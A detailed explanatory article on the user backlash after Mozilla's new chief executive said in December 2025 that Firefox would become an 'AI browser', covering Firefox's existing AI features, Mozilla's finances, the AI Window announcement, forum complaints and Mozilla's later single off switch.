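# The user backlash against Mozilla's plan to make Firefox an AI browser

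## Firefox, Mozilla and AI features before December 2025

Firefox is a free, open-source web browser that Mozilla released in 2004 and still develops. On 16 December 2025, Mozilla's new chief executive wrote that Firefox would become an "AI browser". Mozilla did not define the phrase, which usually means a browser with an assistant that can read pages, answer questions about them or act for the user. Many Firefox users objected, and in February 2026 Mozilla announced settings that block the browser's generative AI features. By December 2025, Firefox had contained some form of AI for two years, and Mozilla had already angered some of the public twice that year, over its terms of use in February and over a planned AI assistant in November.

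### Mozilla's structure and income

The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit organisation, owns a group of businesses, including the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox and has no outside shareholders. In its annual report, Mozilla (2025) expects these businesses to meet a "double bottom line" by building products that fit the Foundation's idea of the internet as a public resource and earning money that goes back to the Foundation.

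Most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine in most countries, though users can choose another. Firefox-related income was $658.5 million in 2024, but that includes more than search, so it is only an upper limit on Google's payments. Mozilla also reports about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt.

The technology site gHacks, in *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024), called such dependence on a single company unwise. Mozilla had spent several years trying to reduce it with subscriptions and advertising, but in 2023 income from those sources fell along with search royalties, though total revenue rose. Expenses grew by $71 million to $496 million, and software development accounted for $40 million of the increase.

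Mozilla planned to spend about $650 million in 2026, roughly 80% of it on core products such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. The other 20% was for "trustworthy, open source AI", which included product features, investments in start-ups, and grants. Critics of AI in Firefox often complain that it takes programmers away from the browser. The budget doesn't show whether they are right, because AI work inside Firefox could fall under either category.

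### A small and shrinking share

Mozilla says about 200 million people use Firefox each month. Estimates of its market share vary, but all are small. The most widely quoted come from StatCounter, a company that estimates browser use from visits to websites carrying its code. ITdaily's *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* gives StatCounter's desktop figures at the start of October 2025 as 4.45% for Firefox and 71.86% for Google's Chrome. Firefox's share across desktops, phones and tablets was 2.17% in September, according to Novyny.LIVE's *The world's most popular browser revealed*.

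In mid-November, eWeek's *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In 'AI Window' for Firefox Amid User Pushback* (2025) cited StatCounter desktop shares of 3.86% for Firefox and 78.23% for Chrome. Chrome's gain of more than six points in a few weeks is probably partly measurement noise, since that many people are unlikely to have switched browsers so quickly. PPC Land reported that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 25 million websites and other internet properties, put Firefox at 3.76% of web traffic in July 2025.

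Fewer users make fewer searches, so being Firefox's default search engine becomes worth less to Google. That gave Mozilla a reason to look for something new to offer, but it also made losing loyal users more damaging.

### What "AI" meant in Firefox

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, while much of the other software called AI only sorts, ranks or classifies. Mozilla's help page *Access AI chatbots in Firefox* says generative AI predicts likely text or images from a prompt, and warns that it is not designed to supply definitive facts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose model trained on very large amounts of text.

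Where a model runs matters as much for privacy as what it does. A cloud model runs on a company's servers, so the user's text has to be sent there. The browser downloads an on-device model and runs it on the user's own computer, so the page it works on need not leave the machine. But a model that fits on an ordinary laptop is far smaller than the ones behind the big chatbots, and usually less capable.

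Firefox used both kinds before December 2025.

| Feature | Arrival | Where the data goes | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page translation | 2023 | Stays on the device | Firefox offers to translate a foreign-language page, and the user accepts |
| Image descriptions in PDFs | Tests from 2024 | Stays on the device | The user adds an image to a PDF, and Firefox can propose a description |
| Tab grouping | July 2025 | Stays on the device | The user starts a group, and Firefox suggests a name and more tabs |
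| Link previews | August 2025 | AI processing stays on the device | The user long-presses or right-clicks a link; the AI summary needs a further opt-in |
| Chatbot sidebar | Tests from 2024, general release February 2025 | Goes to the chatbot's provider | The user opens the sidebar and chooses a chatbot |

Some of these features are only loosely "generative". Tab grouping is mostly classification. Mozilla's *See what's behind the link before you click* describes a local model that identifies similar tabs and suggests a group name, which is the only new text. Translation produces new text, but with models built only for that task. The image descriptions are for people who use screen readers, which read pages aloud but can't convey a picture that has no description. The privacy publication Techlore had no problem with an open-source model that runs on the device, but objected to data leaving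 the device to train someone else's model.

Link previews are an example of a local feature. When the user requests one, Firefox fetches the linked page and reads its metadata, which websites supply so that social media can show a title, description and picture. It then extracts the main article with the same code as its Reader View, which reduces a page to its text. If the user has allowed AI key points, a small language model summarizes the beginning of the article. Mozilla's *Exploring on-device AI link previews in Firefox* identifies the model as SmolLM2-360M, which has about 360 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Firefox downloads the model only after the user opts in, according to Mozilla's *Preview webpages in Firefox with link preview*.

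Mozilla told users who wanted to remove the feature to switch previews off in the general settings and delete the model from a separate page for add-ons. In 2025, a user who wanted no AI at all had to find the controls for each feature separately. The February 2026 settings later put such controls in one place.

Firefox's chatbot sidebar gives access to other companies' products, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, rather than to a chatbot built by Mozilla. Users were discussing a test version on Mozilla's forum in June 2024, and one called it "a very silly feature". The sidebar reached ordinary users with Firefox 135 in February 2025, according to Thurrott's *Mozilla Announces AI Window for Firefox*.

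*Access AI chatbots in Firefox* explains that opening a chatbot in the sidebar gives its provider the same information as visiting the chatbot's website in a normal tab. If the user selects a passage and picks a suggested prompt, Firefox sends the passage, the prompt and the page's title. If the user asks for a summary of the page, Firefox also sends the page's content. The provider's terms and privacy policy then apply, and Mozilla has no control over them.

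The AI features that Firefox offered unprompted, such as translation, did their AI processing locally, while the one that sent pages to an AI company did so only if the user chose to use it. By default, an older feature sends what a person types in a search to the search provider as they type, to fetch suggestions, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*. Mozilla was therefore fairly cautious about sending data in its 2025 AI features. But data sharing was only part of what bothered people, and some users no longer trusted what Mozilla said about it.

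### The terms of use, February 2025

On 26 February 2025 Mozilla announced the first terms of use for Firefox. Until then, the company wrote in *Introducing a terms of use and updated privacy notice for Firefox*, it had relied on the browser's open source licence and on public commitments. The terms caused an uproar over a clause under which users who entered information through Firefox would grant Mozilla a "nonexclusive, royalty-free, worldwide license to use that information", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Revises Firefox Terms of Use After Inflaming Users Over Data Usage*. The clause limited this use to helping users navigate and interact with online content as they indicated. Mozilla quickly added a note saying that it needed the licence for basic functions and gained no ownership of anyone's data.

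The note did not calm people, and two days later Mozilla rewrote the clause. The new wording, given in *An update on our terms of use* (2025), limits the licence to "doing as you request with the content you input in Firefox". Mozilla also removed a reference to its Acceptable Use Policy. Ajit Varma, Firefox's vice president of product, conceded that an attempt at clarity had caused confusion and concern.

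Mozilla did not restore its blanket promise never to sell users' data, which users had also noticed was missing from its privacy FAQ. It said it had removed the promise because of how some laws define a "sale". California's privacy law includes almost any transfer of personal information to another business for money or "other valuable consideration", and Virginia and Colorado have similar laws. Mozilla said it did not sell data in the way most people understand the word, but acknowledged sharing some data with partners for advertisements on the new-tab page and sponsored suggestions in the search bar. It said it did so after removing potentially identifying details, combining many users' data or applying other privacy technology.

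The explanation is plausible, since the definition in the California law is that broad. But in giving it, Mozilla also confirmed that Firefox earned money from arrangements that might count as selling data under some laws, which users could not have known from the old promise. The revised terms drew 146 replies on Mozilla's forum. One user compared the deleted lines with the new ones and felt sad "for what Mozilla used to be".

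Neither version of the licence clause mentioned AI, but users' distrust extended to Mozilla's AI features. When Mozilla assured users in November that they were "in control", one replied that Mozilla had repeated the phrase countless times and that it "wasn't always true".

### AI Window, November 2025

Along with that assurance, Varma announced AI Window on 13 November 2025 in Mozilla's *Introducing AI, the Firefox way*. It was to be a third type of window, in addition to the ordinary and private ones, where users could chat with an assistant while browsing. In November, users could only join a waiting list. Mozilla released a beta in 2026 under the name Smart Window.

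Varma called the feature "completely opt-in". AI companies had begun to make their own browsers, which he said forced users to choose between using AI all the time and not using it at all. He also argued that AI was becoming a common way to reach the web, and that an independent browser maker should help shape how that happened. The same day, Jolie Huang, a senior product manager, invited comments on Mozilla's forum in *Building AI the Firefox way*. She promised that users would choose which AI model to use. She also acknowledged that many people wanted no AI in their browser, and said Mozilla would "soon" provide settings to control how Firefox used AI "(or not)". Mozilla had therefore promised some kind of control a month before the December protest, though Huang gave no date and did not mention one switch for all AI features.

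The response was hostile. Manual do Usuário's *I think nobody wants AI in Firefox, Mozilla*, published the next day, counted 52 replies, all of which rejected the idea. Many said the money and programmers should go to speed, memory use and old bugs. Others asked for AI as a separate extension, and one of them pointed out in the thread that Mozilla (2025) had opened that download numbers would then show how many people wanted it. Another thought it "ridiculously disingenuous" to call a feature opt-in merely because users could leave its window closed. Some suspected Mozilla of courting investors, though a foundation owns the company outright. A user called glyph, replying to Jolie, thought the problem was governance rather than settings, because users objected to Mozilla developing the feature at all.

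A few people disagreed. One AI sceptic wrote that everyone they talked to "out in the real world" was using it, and told Mozilla not to be discouraged by a loud minority. Another wanted an open source alternative before the well-funded companies took over. A deaf user would have welcomed language models, but only for automatic captions. Mozilla's handling of the thread made things worse. An employee thanked an anonymous supporter, and several users complained that Mozilla had given the hundreds of critics hardly any answer beyond talk of an off switch.

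None of this shows what Firefox users as a whole thought. People who post on a browser maker's forum are a tiny and unusually committed fraction of Firefox's roughly 200 million users, and Manual do Usuário's author, despite his headline, said he did not know whether they represented the majority.

The writer Anil Dash, who had just hosted the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona and counts people at Mozilla as friends, argued that Firefox should protect people who use AI, since scolding them had not worked. In *I know you don't want them to want AI, but…*, Dash (2025) accepted most of the complaints about the big AI companies but pointed out that hundreds of millions of people visit their chatbots by choice. He compared this with the early 2000s, when Firefox won over Internet Explorer users by blocking pop-up advertisements. Experts were glad of this for their friends' sake, even if they never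 visited sites with pop-ups themselves.

It is a good argument for a safer assistant, but a weaker one for putting that assistant inside Firefox or for thinking Mozilla could build it without neglecting the browser. Many of the forum's critics had pressed those two points. Dash agreed with them that Mozilla should provide a button that shuts off all AI features, though he believed that only "a tiny percentage of people" wanted one and gave no figures.

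## What Mozilla's new chief executive announced on 16 December 2025

A month after announcing AI Window, Mozilla appointed Anthony Enzor-DeMeo chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation. He had worked there for about a year, most recently as general manager of Firefox, and had earlier held senior product jobs at businesses such as the online furniture shop Wayfair. He replaced Laura Chambers, the interim chief executive, who returned to the board. Varma became Head of Firefox, according to Mozilla's (2025) press release of 16 December. The same day, Enzor-DeMeo published a post on the company's blog, and the technology news site The Verge ran an interview with him.

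### The post

Enzor-DeMeo's post on Mozilla's blog is mostly about trust. He wrote that when he joined Mozilla, he could already see trust becoming "the defining issue in technology", and that companies would win or lose it in the browser. He said AI was changing how people searched, shopped and made decisions, often in ways they could not see. He thought people wanted software that was fast and modern "but also honest about what it does". He believed Mozilla was well placed to make it because people trusted the brand and Firefox had users worldwide.

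He wanted Mozilla to become "the trusted software company", and explained what that meant in three bullet points:

- People must have "agency" over every Mozilla product. They should be able to understand what it does with their data and how it uses AI, and the controls should be simple. This point includes the promise that "AI should always be a choice — something people can easily turn off."
- The business model must "align with trust", and Mozilla will grow through "transparent monetization that people recognize and value".
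- Firefox will grow into "a broader ecosystem of trusted software". It will remain Mozilla's anchor and "evolve into a modern AI browser", with other products around it.

The list is about 110 words long, and the promise of a choice comes a few lines before the phrase "AI browser". That promise did not reassure everyone. In *New Mozilla CEO*, the blogger Michael Tsai's collection of reactions, one commenter approved of the items until the last one, to which they responded "uh oh".

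Enzor-DeMeo then said that Mozilla would judge itself by its double bottom line of mission and money. For the next three years, that meant investing in AI that reflects the principles in the Mozilla Manifesto and earning more of its money outside search.

The new chief executive gave no figures, but Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, had set targets in November in *Rewiring Mozilla*, a post on Mozilla's blog. Surman wanted revenue from sources other than search to grow by 20% a year, and at least three companies in the group to earn $25 million or more each. He also wanted every Mozilla organisation to build AI that advanced the Mozilla manifesto. He promised that no one would have to use AI in Firefox or Thunderbird.

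OMG! Ubuntu (2025), a news site for users of the Ubuntu operating system, took this strategy to mean that every Mozilla product would have to add AI features that made money. That goes further than Surman's targets. His AI target applies to organisations rather than individual products, and any income from outside search counts towards the revenue target, whether it is related to AI or not. But Surman wanted more AI and more money from the same organisations over the same three years, so it isn't surprising that a critic linked the two.

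The post did not define "AI browser". Linux Magazine's *Mozilla Plans to AI-ify Firefox* pointed out that Enzor-DeMeo did not say whether Firefox would become "agentic", meaning able to carry out tasks for the user, or would just have an AI component that people could switch on or off. He also did not explain how AI would make money.

"Easily turn off" was also vague. It could mean one switch for everything or a separate setting for each feature, and it left unclear whether new features would start on or off. "Turn off? So, enabled by default, then," OMG! Ubuntu (2025) concluded in December. That is a natural reading, but people can also turn off something they chose to turn on. For example, Varma wrote on Mozilla's blog in November that AI Window was opt-in and that anyone who tried it and disliked it could switch it off. The December press release called it "fully optional". But Enzor-DeMeo's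 post never mentioned AI Window, so anyone who read only the post had no example of what he meant.

### The interview in The Verge

In his interview with Enzor-DeMeo for The Verge, *Mozilla's new CEO is doubling down on an AI future for Firefox*, David Pierce reported that an "AI Mode" would come to Firefox in 2026 and let users choose among several models. Some would be open-source, some would run on Mozilla's own cloud service, and others would come from big AI companies that Enzor-DeMeo did not name. AI Mode was probably another name for AI Window, which Surman expected in early 2026 and which also offered a choice of models, but Pierce did not connect the two.

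Mozilla had no plans to train its own large language model "anytime soon", Pierce wrote. Enzor-DeMeo presented this as an advantage. "We're not incentivized to push one model or the other," he told Pierce. Google, by contrast, makes both Chrome and Gemini, so it has an obvious reason to steer Chrome's users towards Gemini.

He also tried to head off the worry that AI would distract Mozilla from Firefox. He said the top priority was "still building the best browser", which he called the core business, and that it "would take a lot" to change his mind. New products would probably have links to Firefox. For example, Mozilla's VPN, which hides a user's internet address from the sites they visit, would come to the browser in 2026.

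### The remark about ad blockers

A passage in the interview about ad blockers, unrelated to AI, caused a separate row. Pierce wrote that Enzor-DeMeo "could begin to block ad blockers in Firefox" and estimated that this would "bring in another $150 million", but that "he doesn't want to do that. It feels off-mission."

All of this is Pierce's paraphrase, so it is unclear whether Enzor-DeMeo himself used the word "off-mission" or what question he was answering. Pierce did not say whether the $150 million was yearly or where it would come from. If it was yearly, it would equal nearly a quarter of Firefox-related income in 2024. Search is a plausible source, since ad blockers can hide the advertisements on results pages, and Google's payments to Mozilla depend on search advertising.

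Ad blocking is one of the clearest reasons to choose Firefox over Chrome. Google has changed the rules for Chrome extensions so that the full version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, no longer works there, but it still works in Firefox. Even a rejected plan to block ad blockers alarmed people who had switched to Firefox to keep using them.

A blogger called Bruno, whom Tsai quotes in *New Mozilla CEO*, thought the remark hinted that Mozilla had at some point considered the idea. He read Enzor-DeMeo's "doesn't want to" as a wink, though he said this might be just him and hoped he was wrong. The Linux account nixCraft was less tentative when it linked to his essay on the social network Mastodon, asking whether Enzor-DeMeo was "issuing threats to the users of an open-source project".

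FishQueen2099 also linked to the essay in a thread on Mozilla's forum, *CEO now saying Firefox could axe adblocker support in the future*, and asked Mozilla to clarify. The post quoted Pierce's passage accurately, but the thread's title presented an option Enzor-DeMeo had rejected as something he might do. All seven replies were hostile, and one read, in full, "Sounds like a threat." Another user, TiltedW, was angry that Enzor-DeMeo only "feels" that blocking ad blockers is off-mission, because TiltedW considered it completely incompatible with Mozilla's mission. That objection depends on the word "feels", which may have been Pierce's.

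On a plain reading, Enzor-DeMeo was saying that Mozilla would give up a large sum for its principles. But "doesn't want to" is weaker than "never will", and ten months earlier Mozilla had withdrawn a promise never to sell data. The figure he gave is weak evidence that Mozilla intended to block ad blockers, because someone who had just spent a year running Firefox would be expected to know roughly what they cost it. Some readers nonetheless saw the figure's precision as a sign that Mozilla had studied the plan.

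Mozilla has since moved towards supporting more ad blocking. In June 2026, Varma confirmed that it was testing ad blocking built into Firefox, using common filter lists such as EasyList (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In August, Firefox's Bluesky account promised that support for uBlock Origin "isn't going anywhere", according to PC Gamer's *Firefox stunts on Edge as Microsoft gears up to neuter adblockers* (2026). Mozilla then announced an optional built-in blocker for iPhones and iPads in *Reduce clutter and distractions with Ad Blocker for Firefox on iOS* (2026).

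### The business case for an AI browser

Mozilla believed people were about to reconsider their choice of browser for the first time in many years. OpenAI had launched a browser called Atlas, and the AI search company Perplexity had one called Comet. Google and Microsoft were adding AI to Chrome and Edge. *Mozilla’s new CEO says AI is coming to Firefox*, by Ram Iyer (2025) for TechCrunch, described this as a fresh challenge to the established browsers after more than a decade. Enzor-DeMeo called the browser "AI's next battleground" in the press release. Surman said, in remarks that Tsai also quoted, that people had written browsers off as a commodity, but the market was now "really in motion again".

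If that was right, Firefox faced an opportunity as well as a threat. Mozilla could not outspend Google or OpenAI, but it could offer AI to people who wanted it but did not trust the companies selling it. "What I've seen with AI is an erosion of trust," Enzor-DeMeo told Pierce. He thought Firefox's 200 million monthly users were enough to build on, even though Chrome had around four billion.

In its press release, Mozilla also said that Firefox use on phones had grown by 13% in the past year, the second year in a row of double-digit growth, and that desktop use had "begun to stabilize". It gave no desktop figures. It also didn't credit AI features with the mobile growth, so the growth shows that Firefox could still attract people but isn't evidence that AI was the way to attract them.

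Enzor-DeMeo also made a financial case, telling Pierce that Mozilla needed "revenue diversification away from Google", but not necessarily "away from the browser". Pierce got the impression that Enzor-DeMeo hoped to achieve this with subscriptions, advertising and "maybe a few search and AI placement deals", in which a company pays for a prominent position in the browser. Enzor-DeMeo was also optimistic that more people would pay for Mozilla's VPN and Monitor, a privacy service.

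The placement deals are hard to reconcile with his claim that Mozilla had no incentive to favour one model, because an AI company that paid to be the default assistant, as Google does for search, would create one. A commenter on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, thought Enzor-DeMeo's sentence was missing the word "yet". OMG! Ubuntu made the same point at more length. Firefox had recently added Perplexity as a search option, and the site thought deals like that were probably Mozilla's only realistic replacement for Google's money, or at least a way to bargain with Google.

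Companies pay to be a browser's default because most people don't change default settings. Users still have a choice if they can change the default, but a browser that promotes itself as trustworthy has more to lose from such a deal than its rivals do.

OMG! Ubuntu also had a broader objection. Mozilla's competitors had their own models, data centres and billions to spend, while Mozilla would be offering other companies' AI as a way to resist those same companies. If the plan drove away existing users without attracting new ones, Firefox might not survive. But the site accepted that Mozilla's dilemma was real, and it remains. In August 2026, Mozilla warned that it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" if it lost Google's payments, according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026).

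### How the press summarised it

Mozilla's titles for the post and the press release emphasised trust and didn't mention AI, but news editors put AI in their headlines. Some headlines were neutral, such as Bloomberg Law's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) and Fast Company's *Firefox maker Mozilla appoints new CEO* (2025), which went on to mention "its AI era". Others were more dramatic, such as Slashdot's *Mozilla's New CEO Bets Firefox's Future on AI* (2025).

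Enzor-DeMeo had used the phrase "AI browser" once, and two headlines repeated it. BetaNews ran the headline "Mozilla has a new CEO and plans to make Firefox an AI browser". Windows Central's headline was that Mozilla "says Firefox will evolve into an AI browser" and that "nobody is happy about it". Neither headline mentioned that the AI would be optional. A day later, Iyer's headline in TechCrunch said that AI was coming to Firefox "but will remain a choice".

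The articles usually gave a fuller account than their headlines. Windows Central quoted the promise of a choice and called it good news, and Slashdot's summary mentioned that users could turn AI off. Both simplified slightly. Windows Central wrote that Firefox would become an AI browser "over the next three years", but Enzor-DeMeo had been referring to investment and revenue, and had set no date for the AI browser. Slashdot's summary said that Mozilla would not train its own large language model, but left out Pierce's qualifier, "anytime soon".

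"Nobody is happy" was also an exaggeration. Windows Central based it on posts on X, one of which had more than 380,000 views. Most early comments on Slashdot were hostile too, but one commenter approved of giving AI users a choice, and another would have been satisfied with an off button.

The headlines do not explain the whole reaction. Enzor-DeMeo chose the phrase "AI browser" himself, and later admitted that he "missed the message". The phrase was more newsworthy than the post's promise that AI would be optional, which Mozilla had been making since November. Windows Central also doubted that this promise would have satisfied the critics, because many of them did not want Mozilla to build AI features at all.

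## What users objected to, and what was said in reply

Within hours of Enzor-DeMeo's post, users were objecting to it on Mozilla Connect, the company's feedback forum, and on Mozilla Support, where people usually ask for technical help. Others complained on Reddit, other social media and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Some users were mistaken about what Firefox did with their data, but many had reasonable objections, and some wanted things that no Firefox setting could give them.

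### The size of the protest

On Mozilla Connect, the main thread about the post was smaller than the one Jolie Huang had opened in November to announce AI Window. Complaints in Huang's thread picked up again after 16 December. Mozilla Support had several threads, including a long complaint titled *Please Stop Compromising User Trust and Utilizing AI* and a shorter one titled *Anti-AI*. An early count for Hacker News survives on Frontpage, which republishes Hacker News threads.

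| Discussion | Size | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Window thread, Mozilla Connect | 966 replies | 3 February 2026 |
| Thread on Enzor-DeMeo's post, Mozilla Connect | 88 replies | 10 September 2026 |
| Enzor-DeMeo's post on Hacker News | 419 comments | 16 December 2025, after about six hours |
| *Please Stop Compromising User Trust*, Mozilla Support | 11 replies, 522 views | 30 April 2026 |
| *Anti-AI*, Mozilla Support | 5 replies, 241 views | 16 April 2026 |

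The two biggest numbers are easy to misread because the AI Window total combines the November and December protests, and many of the early comments on Hacker News were about Brendan Eich. Eich is a former Mozilla chief executive who resigned after protests over his donation to a campaign against same-sex marriage.

Even if each of the 966 replies came from a different person, those people would make up only about one in 200,000 Firefox users, and people who are content with their browser have little reason to visit its feedback forum. The user DiogoConstantin argued on Mozilla Connect that a considerable part of Firefox's users clearly disliked AI, because every new AI feature brought "an avalanche of negative feedback". But a small group that complains every time could produce as much feedback.

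Forums can also miss unhappy users. JR Conlin, a developer who left Mozilla in 2026 after more than 15 years, said they often leave without complaining (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Mozilla later had better figures. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. In December 2025, people outside Mozilla could say little more than Maruccia did in *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback*, which attributed the backlash to "a portion" of Firefox's users.

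The threads show how strongly some users felt. Several had opened accounts just to protest. A user called PennyPM had used Firefox since about 2008 and had never before wanted to comment on anything Mozilla did. Another, who claimed to have brought more than 50 people to Firefox, had started uninstalling it and planned to persuade relatives at Christmas to stop using it.

Such people matter more to Firefox than to most browsers. Chrome, Edge and Safari come with people's devices, while most Firefox users have to install it themselves. Conlin thought Firefox had grown because enthusiasts installed it on their families' computers and talked about it at work. It is unknown how many of those who threatened to leave did so, but leaving was easy. In the FreeBSD Forums thread *Firefox to go full AI with new CEO*, one user described moving to Waterfox, a fork of Firefox, and copying over their settings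 by logging into their Firefox account.

### "Always a choice" and "AI browser"

Many people thought Enzor-DeMeo had contradicted himself. In *AI is not wanted, or needed, in a browser*, Begging4OpenWeb quoted his promise that AI would always be a choice and then, two bullet points later, his plan for a "modern AI browser".

The two are compatible if taken literally, since a browser can contain an assistant that people are free to ignore. Brokatt, a commenter on GamingOnLinux (2025), made roughly this point, writing that Mozilla had so far kept its word that AI would be optional and that they would uninstall Firefox "in a heartbeat" if that changed. Even Catkyn, who called the announcement some of the worst possible news, believed Firefox was the only browser left that let people turn AI features off permanently.

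Turning off the AI features was harder than Enzor-DeMeo had promised. Some of the settings were in about:config, a page of advanced options that Firefox opens only after a warning. One user complained that Mozilla talked big about transparency and control but hid the off switches there. The user ConsiderBirds kept missing some of the settings when setting up other devices, and called the promise a lie.

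Mozilla had already accepted this criticism. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Varma told Reddit users in October that by the middle of 2026 Mozilla would make it simpler to use AI or avoid it completely. On 14 November, Mozilla replied in the AI Window thread that it was working on "a single, easy switch". One user complained on 18 December that Mozilla was talking about a switch only "because of the howling". Varma's promise came before both waves of protest, though Enzor-DeMeo's post would have been a good place to repeat it.

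Other critics were more concerned with what kind of browser Firefox was. A user called raster said people had already chosen by coming to Firefox to avoid AI. Jan_Caltrop compared Mozilla to a vegetarian restaurant that hires someone to cook meat, which they do badly. Another user extended the comparison. At first, the restaurant serves a raw chicken nugget on a separate plate with every order, and customers can send it back. A week later the nugget is on the same plate as the food, and eventually the waiter is stirring nuggets into the curry and telling people to pick them out.

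The customer has lost very little at the first stage, so the comparison depends on the later stages and on the belief that optional things don't stay optional. ReiA asked how long it would be before the "optional" features were so deeply embedded that nobody could turn them off.

That has not happened, because Mozilla added a single switch in February 2026. But the AI code has become harder to remove. In the summer of 2026, Sarah Jamie Lewis tried to delete all of it from Firefox, as she describes in *Thoughts on the Future of Web Browsers* (2026). Her patch changed 1,605 files and removed 852,297 lines. She argued that such features were large, increasingly tied into the core of the browser, and did not belong there. The line count doesn't show how much of this code runs when the features are off, so it is weak evidence that they slow Firefox down. But a switch could never fully satisfy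 people who share her view, or who agreed with the user ALee that "turning off AI is not enough".

### Where browsing data would go

Many users had chosen Firefox for its privacy and assumed AI would end that privacy. In a long complaint on Mozilla Support, a user called Blizzrdball wrote that the AI features were all on by default and forced people to hand over data "without express consent". Another complaint there was about having to keep turning off "new data-stealing AI settings".

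This was mostly wrong about Firefox in December 2025, when only the chatbot sidebar sent text to an AI company, and only after the user had chosen a chatbot. Some people valued Firefox for running its other AI features on their own computers. One commenter, in a separate Hacker News discussion copied by Frontpage, wrote that it was "such peace of mind" to know that translation happened entirely locally.

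The fear was more reasonable for the features Mozilla planned next. Enzor-DeMeo had told Pierce that some models in the coming AI Mode would run in the cloud. The assistant Mozilla eventually released is optional, but it "collects and processes certain information about your browsing activity", according to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*.

Running a model locally also doesn't make it more accurate. Two users on Mozilla Connect, altaratlas and Onko, said they wouldn't trust a language model even if it never sent anything anywhere. A lawyer in the AI Window thread there had asked their legal research service for an AI summary of a case they had argued before a state supreme court about 30 years earlier. The summary was nonsense, but the lawyer thought they might have found it useful if they hadn't written the briefs themselves.

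That was one summary from another company's product, but the same problem bothered eevee. *Wary of Mozilla leadership* describes language models as technology for producing text that sounds confident "whether or not it is". eevee's example from Mozilla was Shake to Summarize, an iPhone feature that summarises an article when the user shakes the phone. eevee expected it to produce something that "may or may not resemble the original".

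Mistakes matter more in some AI features than in others. Someone who can't read Portuguese may welcome a rough translation because they couldn't read the page without it. Mistakes in a summary are harder to accept because the user could have read the article instead.

### Developers' time

A switch also did not address the objection that Mozilla was working on the wrong things. In a reply to Huang on Mozilla Connect, a user called jamestomasino objected both to having AI in the browser and to Mozilla putting its "energy and focus" into it. A commenter on GamingOnLinux argued that even if AI was optional and harmless, developers who put all their effort into it would have little left for improving Firefox.

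People wanted Mozilla to work instead on keyboard shortcuts they could change, mouse gestures that worked properly, and better support for web apps, which are websites that behave like installed programs. One told Huang to work through the most popular requests on Mozilla's forum.

Mozilla replied in November that its priority was still "a fast, reliable, and independent browser". Enzor-DeMeo said much the same in December. Neither statement shows how many programmers were working on each project.

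Conlin's criticism carries more weight because he had seen this from inside Mozilla. He described new leaders arriving with big plans to gain daily users, usually by adding features already in Chrome or Edge, then trying more of the same when that failed. He said that if he were chief executive, he would "be boring for a while", fix old bugs and make big changes opt-in. He was a departing employee with grievances, and PiunikaWeb's account of his post has no staffing figures, but he agreed with much of what outsiders had been saying for months.

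The best reply was that Firefox had been losing users long before it had any AI. One person on Lemmy, a discussion network similar to Reddit, said the decline had lasted well over ten years and had nothing to do with AI, though another thought user numbers had been fairly flat for the past five years. Someone else argued that being "just a browser" was no longer enough, and was willing to "let them cook" because Enzor-DeMeo at least seemed to understand the importance of user choice.

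This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Firefox would be thriving if Mozilla had ignored AI, but it doesn't show that AI will help. One Lemmy commenter compared adding it to having a baby to save a failing marriage. A former Mozilla worker on Hacker News, who was "not an AI hater", doubted that Mozilla could compete with so many good AI products. In Mozilla's place, they would have bought an excellent email provider and concentrated on privacy and online identity, but they admitted they didn't know if that would work either.

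AI can also save developers time. In an interview for Techlore's *Is Firefox AI Private?*, Adam Fishman, Mozilla's vice president of product, said that the AI company Anthropic had used its Claude Opus model to find 22 security vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. This use of AI improved the basic browser, but most of the protest was about adding AI features for users.

### Trust

Blizzrdball, who had used Firefox for two decades, began by objecting to the February 2025 terms of use, calling them "a massive breach of trust". They believed the terms let Mozilla claim ownership of people's content and use it to train language models, though Mozilla had said it gained no ownership and the licence clause didn't mention AI. They also thought they could no longer inspect Firefox's code, but it was still open source. Ten months after Mozilla rewrote the terms, Blizzrdball had either not seen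 its explanations or not been convinced by them.

Others had older, better-founded complaints. Mozilla had built Pocket, a service for saving articles to read later, into everyone's Firefox before it owned the company behind it. A Hacker News commenter called this an unforced error because Mozilla could have offered Pocket as an optional extension. Someone in the AI Window thread recalled people's alarm when an add-on promoting a television show appeared in their browsers. The same person said that settings they had turned off kept coming back on.

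With this history in mind, the user Entity411 expected Mozilla to treat silence as consent and quietly enable AI months or years later. Brokatt's answer still applies, because Mozilla had so far kept its promise about AI. Firefox's code is also public, so outsiders can check whether a switch works. But this reassures only people who know someone able to check, and the code doesn't show what Mozilla will decide next year.

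In eevee's view, trust "is not currency to be spent", and Enzor-DeMeo and other executives had not earned the trust he wanted to build on. Developers had created Firefox, and "weird nerds" had recommended it to their families.

An open letter on Reddit's Firefox forum also criticized Mozilla's leaders. Its author pointed out that a post about agency and choice had "little mention of user input or feedback", and accused Mozilla of "a pattern of struggling to implement and support basic features". The author also argued that people loved Firefox because it was unlike Google and Microsoft, so it didn't need to copy them to succeed. Tangermann quoted these passages in *After Outcry, Firefox Promises “Kill Switch” That Turns Off All AI Features*. Enzor-DeMeo replied to the letter and promised a clear way to turn AI off. This was a real concession, but the letter's author had asked for leaders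 who listened before deciding on a direction.

On Mozilla Support, at least five threads received the same paragraph in reply. It said Firefox would "always remain a browser built around user control" and promised more controls in the first quarter of 2026. In the thread *Anti-AI*, the original poster called it a "copy-paste answer" and told Mozilla to collect the negative feedback and show it to the people in charge.

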